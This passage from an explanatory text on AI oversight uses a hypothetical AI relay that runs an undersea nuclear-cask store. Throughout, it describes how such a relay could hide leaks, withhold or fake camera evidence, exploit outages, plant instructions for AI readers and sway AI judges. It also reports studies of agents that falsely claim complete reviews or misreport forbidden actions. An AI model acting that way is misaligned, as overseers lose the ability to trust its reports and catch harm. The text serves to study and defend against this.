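and signs the result. Removing, replacing or moving one recording changes every later hash. This protects the past better than numbers alone. Suppose the relay steals the camera's key and makes a new recording with the number 7,414. If the overseer already holds the hash for recording 7,500, the replacement won't fit.

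The *Media Signing Specification* (2026) from ONVIF, an industry group that sets standards for network cameras, combines the two methods. The camera divides video into short groups of frames and, for each group, signs a hash of the contents, a running counter, the start and end times, and the hash of the previous group's first frame. It normally also includes a hash of every frame, so checking software can report that a video is authentic but has frames missing. In a mode that saves bandwidth, the camera leaves out these individual hashes, so the software can detect a problem with a group but can't identify which frame is missing.

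According to ONVIF's *Media Signing Add-on*, a user can export a selected period of the video and the clip will still pass the check. This helps a police force that needs only ten minutes of footage, but it means a valid clip is complete only between its first and last frames. The relay could send the ten minutes before a robot dropped a cask, and nothing in the clip would show that the recording continued.

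*Heartbeats* help the overseer detect missing endings. At fixed intervals, perhaps once a minute, the camera sends a signed message containing its latest sequence number and hash, even if it has recorded nothing new. If the last heartbeat has sequence number 7,500 and the recordings stop at 7,460, the overseer knows that 40 recordings are missing. If the heartbeats stop too, the overseer knows to within a minute when contact ended.

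An *append-only log* protects recordings after they reach the archive. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* describes one designed for an untrusted record keeper. Auditors regularly challenge the record keeper to prove that a particular entry is still there, and that today's log contains everything in yesterday's log, unchanged and in the same order. Because the design uses a hash tree, proving that one entry is present in a log of a million takes only about 20 hashes.

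The log has two limits that matter at the store, both of which Crosby and Wallach state. It protects only entries made before the record keeper turned dishonest, and it assumes that whoever supplies the entries is honest. A relay that runs the log could also keep two versions and show one to the overseer and the other to the company. To catch this, the overseer and the company should use a connection the relay doesn't control to compare the root hashes they have received.

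*Commitment before the request* requires the relay to fix its evidence before it learns what the overseer will check. At the end of the month, it sends a single root hash that covers a picture of every cask. The overseer then picks 50 casks at random, and the relay must return those pictures with the hashes that connect them to the root. It can't retake the picture of cask 412 after learning that the overseer wants it. For the pressure tests, the relay likewise announces in advance that it will run 20 tests, and the overseer expects 20 numbered results.

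| Method | What it exposes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence numbers | A recording missing from the middle | Recordings cut from the end |
| Hash chain | A recording that the relay removed, replaced or moved | Recordings cut from the end |
| Heartbeats | A cut-off ending or a stopped camera | Events outside the view of a working camera |
| Append-only log | An entry that the relay deleted or rewrote later | A recording that never reached the log |
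| Commitment before the request | A picture that the relay made or swapped after the overseer's choice | A misleading picture from before the commitment |

All five methods work on recordings, so none covers anything that was never in view. If the relay points camera 7 at a blank wall for a month, the overseer receives an unbroken, correctly numbered record of the wall. The methods also can't count attempts that no numbered instrument recorded. A relay that tests a seal 19 times with an unlisted pressure gauge can announce a single test once it has found a seal that passes.

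### How many casks to look at

An overseer who can't look at every cask can look at a random sample. Suppose the store has *N* casks, *d* of them are leaking, and the overseer looks at *n*. A particular leaking cask escapes the sample with probability 1 − *n*/*N*, so all *d* escape with a probability of roughly (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. If β is the highest chance of missing every leak that the overseer will accept, the required sample is

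*n* ≈ *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*)).

For 95% detection, β is 0.05. With 1,000 casks and 10 leaks, *n* is 1,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10)), or about 259.

| Leaking casks out of 1,000 | Casks to view for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 950 |
| 2 | 777 |
| 5 | 451 |
| 10 | 259 |
| 50 | 59 |
| 100 | 30 |

Sampling therefore takes few inspections to find widespread trouble but many to find a single bad cask. A sample of 259 has a 26% chance of including one particular leaking cask. If the leak lasts, checking a new random sample of 259 every month raises the chance of finding that cask to 95% after ten months, though much of its contents may have leaked into the sea by then.

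Sampling also makes surprise visits less effective. The earlier figure of 29% for four random visits applies if the inspectors look at cask 412 every time. If they look at 259 random casks on each visit, the chance falls to about 8%.

The formula holds only if the overseer chooses the casks at random, the relay can't change a cask after the choice, and the view reveals the leak.

To choose casks at random, the overseer needs random numbers that the relay can't predict and a list of casks from the installation records. If the relay supplies the list, it can leave out cask 412. People who choose without random numbers tend to avoid repeats and spread their choices evenly, and a relay could learn these habits.

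The time between choosing a cask and seeing it can matter even more. Suppose ten casks are leaking and the overseer announces all 259 numbers a day in advance. On average, only two or three of the leaking casks will be on the list, so the relay has to disguise only those. The overseer should instead name one cask at a time and expect its picture from a fixed camera within seconds. They also have to be sure the picture shows the cask they named, because a duplicate or repainted number would defeat the sample.

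If a view reveals a leak only with probability *p*, the overseer has to divide the sample size by *p*. With *p* = 0.8 and ten leaks, the sample grows from 259 to about 324. With one leak it would be 1,188, but the store has only 1,000 casks. Even if the overseer looks at all of them, the chance of finding the single leak is only 80%, so they would need a better view or a second look from another side.

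### Who points the camera

If the overseer chooses the cask but the relay chooses the angle, the overseer may get 259 pictures of north sides. The overseer should therefore choose the angle too. They can send the camera a signed command with a fresh nonce, and the camera can sign the picture together with the nonce and its angle. The relay could still loosen the bracket and turn the whole camera, so that "south" on its scale is really north. Fixed marks on the walls and floor, which the contractor surveyed at installation, would reveal this.

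The relay carries the overseer's commands to the camera, so it can delay them while its robots tidy up. To avoid this, the overseer could load a secret list of random views into the camera's sealed core before installation. The camera would follow the list without receiving messages that the relay could intercept, and the overseer would later check that the pictures match it. A dark dome over the camera would keep the relay from seeing where the lens is pointing. The relay needs some cameras of its own to steer the robots, but separate cameras can supply the evidence.

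A *coverage map* records which parts of the store the cameras have seen. For each patch of each cask, it lists when the patch was last in view and from which camera, distance and angle. Drawing one before installation would reveal permanent blind spots. If a cask has radius *r* and the camera is a distance *D* from its centre line, the camera can see an arc of at most 2 · arccos(*r*/*D*). For a cask 1 metre across and a camera 2.5 metres from its centre, that is about 157° of the 360°. Two cameras on opposite sides leave two unseen strips of about 23° each, so the side wall needs at least three cameras, and the base of the cask would still be out of sight.

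The overseer should also mark a patch of the map as "seen" only if the picture is sharp and bright enough to show the smallest crack that matters. If a camera has 4,000 pixels across a view 2 metres wide, each pixel covers half a millimetre. A crack half a millimetre wide would be only one pixel wide in the picture, so silt or compression could easily hide it.

Coverage in time can be much thinner than coverage in space. If a robot camera spends two minutes at each cask once every 30 days, an event that lasts an hour has about a 0.14% chance of overlapping with a visit. If the relay sets the timetable to hide the event, the chance is zero.

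The overseer should draw the map from the cameras' signed records rather than ask the relay what it covered. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested how well AI agents report their own coverage. They asked 12 models to review collections of files, for example in a security audit, and used the record of each agent's tool calls to check which files it had read. The files always fitted within the model's working memory. The test was also lenient, counting a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent.

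The agents still skipped at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of the reports on these incomplete runs, 80.4% were misleading: 52.8% falsely claimed a complete review and 27.5% didn't mention the gap. Grok-4.6 left the gap unmentioned in 65.9% of its incomplete runs and falsely claimed a complete review in 9.8%. Claude Opus 5 never left a gap unmentioned but falsely claimed a complete review in 59% of its incomplete runs. The same model gave no deceptive reports in the AgentDecept tests, so a good record on one kind of report doesn't guarantee a good record on another.

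The researchers had planted faults in the collections, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. Each agent's tool record was enough to show that it had skipped files. At the store, camera records would likewise show what the relay had skipped, as long as the relay can't edit them.

### Outages as cover

Some pictures will be missing for innocent reasons, and a relay can hide its omissions among them. Suppose silt, flat batteries and lost connections spoil 2% of the pictures each month, and the relay also withholds the pictures of ten leaking casks. The overseer is then missing about 30 pictures instead of the usual 20. Ten extra gaps are a little over twice the usual month-to-month variation, so they might attract attention, but a single extra gap would not.

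The individual gaps are much more informative than the total. Ten of the 30 missing casks are leaking, compared with 1% of the whole store. Checking those 30 would find every leak, while a random sample of 259 casks has only a 95% chance of including even one. The overseer should therefore follow up every gap first, then check a random sample of the rest. The sample is still necessary because a relay that predicts the follow-up would send a flattering picture of cask 412 instead of leaving a gap.

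Repeated gaps are more suspicious than single ones. If 2% of pictures fail at random, the chance that any of the 1,000 casks will lose four or more of its 12 monthly pictures is only about 7%. If one does, it is probably in a bad spot for the camera or something about it is being hidden, and the overseer should look at it in either case.

A relay could also wait for a real outage to move casks. If a storm cuts the cable for three days, the failure statistics will look normal because the storm really happened. The overseer can confirm the storm with a weather service and the power cut with the meter on shore, but these checks only explain why the pictures stopped, not whether casks were moved in the meantime.

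A camera with its own battery and memory can keep recording through the storm even if it stops transmitting, and send everything afterwards with the hash chain intact and signed timestamps to date it. The overseer then gets all three days of footage, but late. If the cameras also stopped recording, continuity of knowledge is lost, and the overseer has to check the casks again.

The overseer could also prevent the robots from working unobserved. A sealed switch in their power supply could monitor the cameras' heartbeat signals and cut the power within a minute if the signals stop. A relay that disabled the cameras would then disable its robots too. But the robots couldn't mend a leak during a camera failure, so the company would need an emergency override. People on land should hold the key to it, and every use should count as a gap.

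## Using AI to read the evidence and to detect faked measurements

Twenty fixed cameras in the store would record 14,400 hours of footage in a 30-day month. Watching all of it would take 90 people working 160 hours each, so the overseer will probably give most of the job to another AI system, a *reader*. The overseer then has to trust the reader, which can miss or hide a crack just as the relay can. But the overseer chooses the reader, runs it on their own computers and decides what it sees.

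Government evaluators already use AI readers for text. NIST (2025) describes a tool that CAISI, its centre for evaluating AI, uses to analyse transcripts of AI agents at work. Three different models score each transcript and rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and the tool combines the scores. For pictures, *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) found that recent models very rarely describe objects that aren't there. The overseer also needs to know how often a reader misses something that is there, and whether the relay can persuade it to change a correct description.

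### Screenshots and a false account of them

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested AI judges that received both the evidence and an agent's own account of it. The researchers collected 800 records of AI agents doing tasks on websites, such as booking and shopping. Each record contained screenshots, the agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote at each step. Another model then rewrote the reasoning but left the screenshots and actions unchanged. Nine models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether the agent had succeeded.

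One task was to find a hot spring package in Beppu, Japan, starting on March 30. The agent clicked March 31, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the task a failure. After the agent's reasoning was rewritten to include a claim that the site had confirmed the correct date, the same model judged the task a success with the same screenshots.

The most effective rewrites invented progress, which raised the share of failed tasks that GPT-4o marked as successful by 27.3 percentage points, from about 29% to about 56%. (The paper's headline figure of "up to 90%" is relative to the starting rate.) Confident wording without new claims typically added 5 to 10 points. Blaming a slow or confusing website added 7.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for o4-mini. GPT-4o's rate still rose by 17.5 points when the researchers replaced the screenshots with written captions, so trouble reading images doesn't fully explain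 the effect.

The experiment was also run with live agents on 50 tasks. One agent was told to report problems plainly, and the other was told to play them down. The two succeeded about equally often, but one judge overestimated the second agent's success rate by 19.6 percentage points and another by 22.9.

Several remedies helped somewhat. A warning not to trust the agent's reasoning cut the increase from 7.5 to 3 points for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, but only from 27 to 18 for GPT-4o and from 36 to 32 for Pixtral-12B. A checklist of what the task required worked less consistently. Asking GPT-4o for 32 verdicts instead of 4 and taking the majority cut the relative increase only from nearly 93% to about 84%.

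The remedies also made the judges reject more real successes, and the strongest lowered recall by 10 to 20 points. Removing the agent's reasoning altogether lowered it by up to 13 points, probably because the judges could no longer tell what some of the actions were for. The researchers conclude that the remedies mostly make judges stricter rather than better at telling real progress from invented progress.

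All nine judges date from 2025 or earlier, and those with stronger visual reasoning were harder to sway, so current models may do better. Unlike the web agents, the relay at the store can also change what the images show.

### Readers that see only signed recordings

A reader that never sees the relay's summary can't be swayed by it, but it may lack information it needs, for example that a dark patch on cask 412 is fresh paint from Tuesday's repair. The reader should therefore get the relay's notes, but, as with the satellite images, only after it has recorded its findings from the signed pictures. A person would then look at every cask for which the notes made the verdict more favorable.

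The relay controls the scene, so its robots could paint "inspected and passed" on a cask, or an instruction addressed to AI readers, and the camera would sign the picture as usual. In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, Gros and Gleave (2026) tried to protect AI judges from instructions hidden in the material they were judging by presenting it as output from a software tool, the kind of input that model makers rank as least trustworthy. The method gave no broad protection across seven models and three tasks. When the judges were marking answers to maths problems, it usually made the attacks more successful.

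Gros and Gleave tested typed text, not painted signs, so their result doesn't show how often a sign would work. The overseer could add a much simpler program that compares each picture with one taken on the day of installation and reports how much has changed. The relay could fool such a program in other ways, but not by giving it instructions.

### Nine judges worth two

The overseer might also use several readers from different developers so that one can catch what another misses. This helps less if the readers often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models,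 even when their developers and designs differed. An overseer would naturally choose the most accurate readers, and those tend to share more errors.

They also found that AI judges gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company. At the store, an AI reader made by the relay's developer may be the least likely to notice the relay's mistakes.

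Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what a panel of such judges is worth. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of φ between pairs, the panel is worth this many independent judges:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) · φ).

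The average correlation, φ, was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth *n* = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise *n* above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The majority vote was no better than the best single judge, and in two further datasets it was worse.

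Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people, and deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. Some of the "errors" may therefore be defensible readings, and whether a cask has a crack is less a matter of opinion. But other tests point the same way:

- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges were worth 3.51 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.
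- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%.

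None of these tests involved inspecting pictures. The closest evidence, which is more encouraging, comes from *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), which describes a committee of vision-language models that voted on which parts of an AI system's answers about images were invented. The committee came first in three of the four languages in a research competition. But the models were specially trained for the task, and a good result doesn't show that their errors were independent.

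Suppose two readers each miss 10% of cracks. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same crack 1% of the time. With the correlation Kohli measured, that would rise to about 4.5%, so adding a second reader would still cut the misses by more than half.

A majority vote may also be the wrong rule for the store. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a correct answer loses the vote when most models agree on a wrong one. The overseer can make use of minority answers by having someone examine every cask that any reader flags, though this produces more false alarms.

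The overseer could mix pictures of known cracks with the real inspection pictures to measure how often readers miss cracks and how often they miss the same ones. The contractor could make the test pictures by photographing damaged casks on land with the same type of camera. This test would measure carelessness better than dishonesty, because a reader helping the relay might recognise the test pictures and flag the cracks in them.

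### Four datasets of faked measurements

An AI that can find cracks can still accept a painted shell, because the shell has no cracks to find. To detect the fake, it has to notice that the good measurements are false. *Measurement tampering* means making measurements look good without achieving the outcome they were meant to track. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt et al., 2023) presents four datasets for testing whether an AI model can detect it.

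Each case has a text that describes what happened, several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer. In the *trusted set*, the cases are simple enough for people to be sure that nobody tampered with the measurements, so they match the truth. In the *untrusted set*, all the measurements may be positive even though the outcome is bad. The researchers call a case with all positive measurements a *fake positive* if the outcome is bad and a *real positive* if it is good. The detector learns from the measurements in both sets but has no access to the true answers for the untrusted set. At the store, the trusted set might be the records from the first months, when engineers planned every movement of the robots. The untrusted set would be the records from later years, when the relay makes its own plans.

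| Dataset | Outcome that matters | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | After a short program runs, a list called a vault still contains a "Diamond" | Shine, hardness and printed name of the contents | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story really reaches its profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | The best technique was useful but far from perfect |
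| Text properties | A text meets a condition that triggers three edits | Whether the edited text contains positive emotions, predictions and film references | The best technique clearly beat the baselines but fell well short of the ceiling |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description asks | Whether it passes each test | No technique beat the baselines |

In one fake positive, a program that should add two numbers doubles the first one instead, so it passes both its tests, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. In another, a robber has taken the diamond, but the vault holds an equally hard rock, and someone has rewritten the functions that report its shine and contents.

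All the techniques start with a language model that can predict the measurements. The simplest baseline trains the model on the trusted set alone and relies on what it learns there generalizing to the other cases. Several others use a *probe*, a simple classifier that works on the model's internal activations. The most successful one overall uses disagreement between measurements. If two are positive and a third is negative, someone has probably tampered with them. The technique trains a probe to tell these mixed cases from the trusted ones, then applies it to cases where all the measurements are positive. This works if successful and failed tampering produce similar activations in the model.

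Another probe learned to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the guess that fakes would look stranger than real positives. A third technique first removed the part of the internal values that encodes "all measurements are positive", since real and fake positives share it.

The researchers used AUROC, the same measure as the AUC for deepfake detectors, to score how well each technique ranked real positives above fake ones. The ceiling was the score of a probe trained on the true answers. The paper shows the scores only in a chart, and its text is inconsistent about the diamonds. Four techniques come close to the ceiling in one passage, but none does in another.

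These were small models even for 2023, with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters. Nobody trained an AI system to evade the detectors, and the researchers expected their simple techniques to fail seriously in some important cases.

### Asking the model what it knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, the approach proposed for the SmartVault, would get the model to report that a measurement is faked when it represents this internally. The overseer could train an extra output to answer "Is cask 412 intact?", but only on cases where people know the answer.

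The main counterexample, from Christiano and colleagues, is that training might produce a *human simulator*, an output that predicts what a person would conclude from the readings. In every training case the person's conclusion is correct, so the human simulator scores as well as an honest output. The two differ only when a fake is good enough to fool people, and then the human simulator's output is "intact". Asking a chatbot directly carries the same risk, because its training text contains what people believed, not facts that nobody could see.

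Roger and colleagues suggest that tampering may be easier to detect than hidden knowledge in general, because failed attempts leave evidence. Suppose the relay's first shell has the right heater but weighs 300 kg too little. The temperature and weight readings are then inconsistent, so the overseer has an example of tampering without having seen the real cask. But a relay that tampers only when it is sure of success would leave no such examples.

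Looking inside a model can also catch honest mistakes. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) used probes to study why two models answered questions about pictures wrongly. They estimate that in 84.4% of one model's errors and 70% of the other's, the model had encoded the necessary visual evidence but failed to use it. Both models were small and older, and the questions concerned plain properties such as colour and shape. If the same holds for hairline cracks, a probe on the model reading the image might detect a crack that its written answer leaves out.

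### Checking for the usual reason

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* learns what a model's internal steps usually look like when it makes a prediction, and flags any case where they differ. It doesn't require the model to answer anything, and the overseer doesn't have to guess in advance how the relay might cheat. For example, the picture of cask 412 normally stays the same from one frame to the next because the same steel reflects the same light. If robots swap the cask between two frames for a shell they built to match, the picture still stays the same, but a model that predicts it correctly may do so by different internal steps.

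A good result can also have a new cause. If the relay invents a better seal, cask 412 stays dry in a way that no training case covers, and the detector may flag it. One answer is for the detector to check only why the leak gauge reads dry and ignore how the cask came to be dry. With the new seal, the gauge still reads dry because the cask is dry. But this requires separating the two steps inside the model, which is much harder than flagging anything unusual. The detector can also make the opposite error and miss a fake if it counts too wide a range of steps as normal.

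Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea on two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each to answer correctly when a name from one group, such as Alice, appeared in the question, and to use an unreliable shortcut when a name from another group, such as Bob, appeared. Detectors then learned from easy questions with Alice-like names and had to spot the shortcut on harder questions, with names they had not met before. The average AUROC across detectors varied greatly:

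| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Adding numbers | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Judging the sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Guessing gives 0.5, so the detectors were useless on some tasks, and no single detector worked across all models and tasks. EleutherAI's *mad research update* reports a higher average, 0.95, for an earlier version of the experiment, but that version used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by noticing the name. Most detectors based on the models' internal values also succeeded and failed in the same cases, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between some of them, so running several would add little.

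The best average for a single detector was 0.936, on Mistral, and that detector could also learn from unlabelled test questions. If its scores for normal and anomalous cases followed bell curves of equal width, and the overseer accepted 10 false alarms per 1,000 normal cases, it would catch about 43% of the anomalous ones. Among detectors that could not learn from test questions, the best on Llama averaged 0.762 and would catch about 9% under the same assumptions.

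### Internal states before a false report

Researchers can also use a probe to look for the false report itself. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) gave AI agents tasks in which one fact, such as a line in a policy, decided whether an important action was allowed. Some agents read the fact, took the forbidden action and then misreported what they had done. Lack of knowledge is very unlikely to explain the false reports, because in one group of especially misleading episodes, showing the agent a true log of its actions just before it wrote its report lowered the rate of false reports only from 80% to 71%.

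The researchers trained a probe on the agents' internal values just before they wrote their reports. On new episodes from three models, it predicted which reports would be false with an AUROC of 0.745. On the same bell-curve assumption, it would catch about 8% of false reports while wrongly flagging 10 of every 1,000 honest ones. That might help the overseer decide which reports to check first, but a report the probe doesn't flag could still be false.

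The overseer may not need a probe if the agent writes openly. Under ordinary conditions, a classifier that used only the text the agent had seen and written scored higher than the probe (0.76 against 0.67). The probe had a clear advantage when agents knew a monitor would read their reasoning and the researchers had told them to keep permissions out of it. It then scored 0.16 higher than an AI monitor that read the reasoning, although the uncertainty range for that difference was 0.01 to 0.28.

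To use such a probe at the store, the overseer would need access to the relay's internal values while it writes, so the company would have to run the relay on an open model or get the model developer's cooperation. The overseer would also need examples of reports known to be false. Fayyazi and colleagues could check each report against a log that the agent didn't control, but at the store such a log may exist only for the early months. Their agents misreported their own actions, not what a camera recorded, and the only pressure to hide those actions came from an instruction. An agent that had learned in training to evade the probe would be a harder test.

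### Outcomes that nobody can measure in time

Methods for detecting measurement tampering assume that the overseer has several measurements that would be reliable without tampering. One objection is that many of the most important tasks have no such measurements.

Roger and colleagues argue that for many tasks it is enough to track concrete results that appear soon and are easy to measure. If an AI system runs a power plant, one of the worst likely failures is that it doesn't generate the electricity and hides this, for example by buying power elsewhere or hacking the meters. Good measurements would reveal this as long as the overseer could detect tampering with them. But Roger and colleagues accept that some work doesn't break down into such results. In AI alignment research, for example, people may recognise a good idea only once the whole problem has been solved.

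Most of what the overseer asks about the casks can be measured, such as their weight, the heat they give off and whether they leak. But if the overseer asks the relay to design a seal that will last 200 years, no measurement made this year can settle whether the design is good. A relay could propose a bad design without having to tamper with anything.
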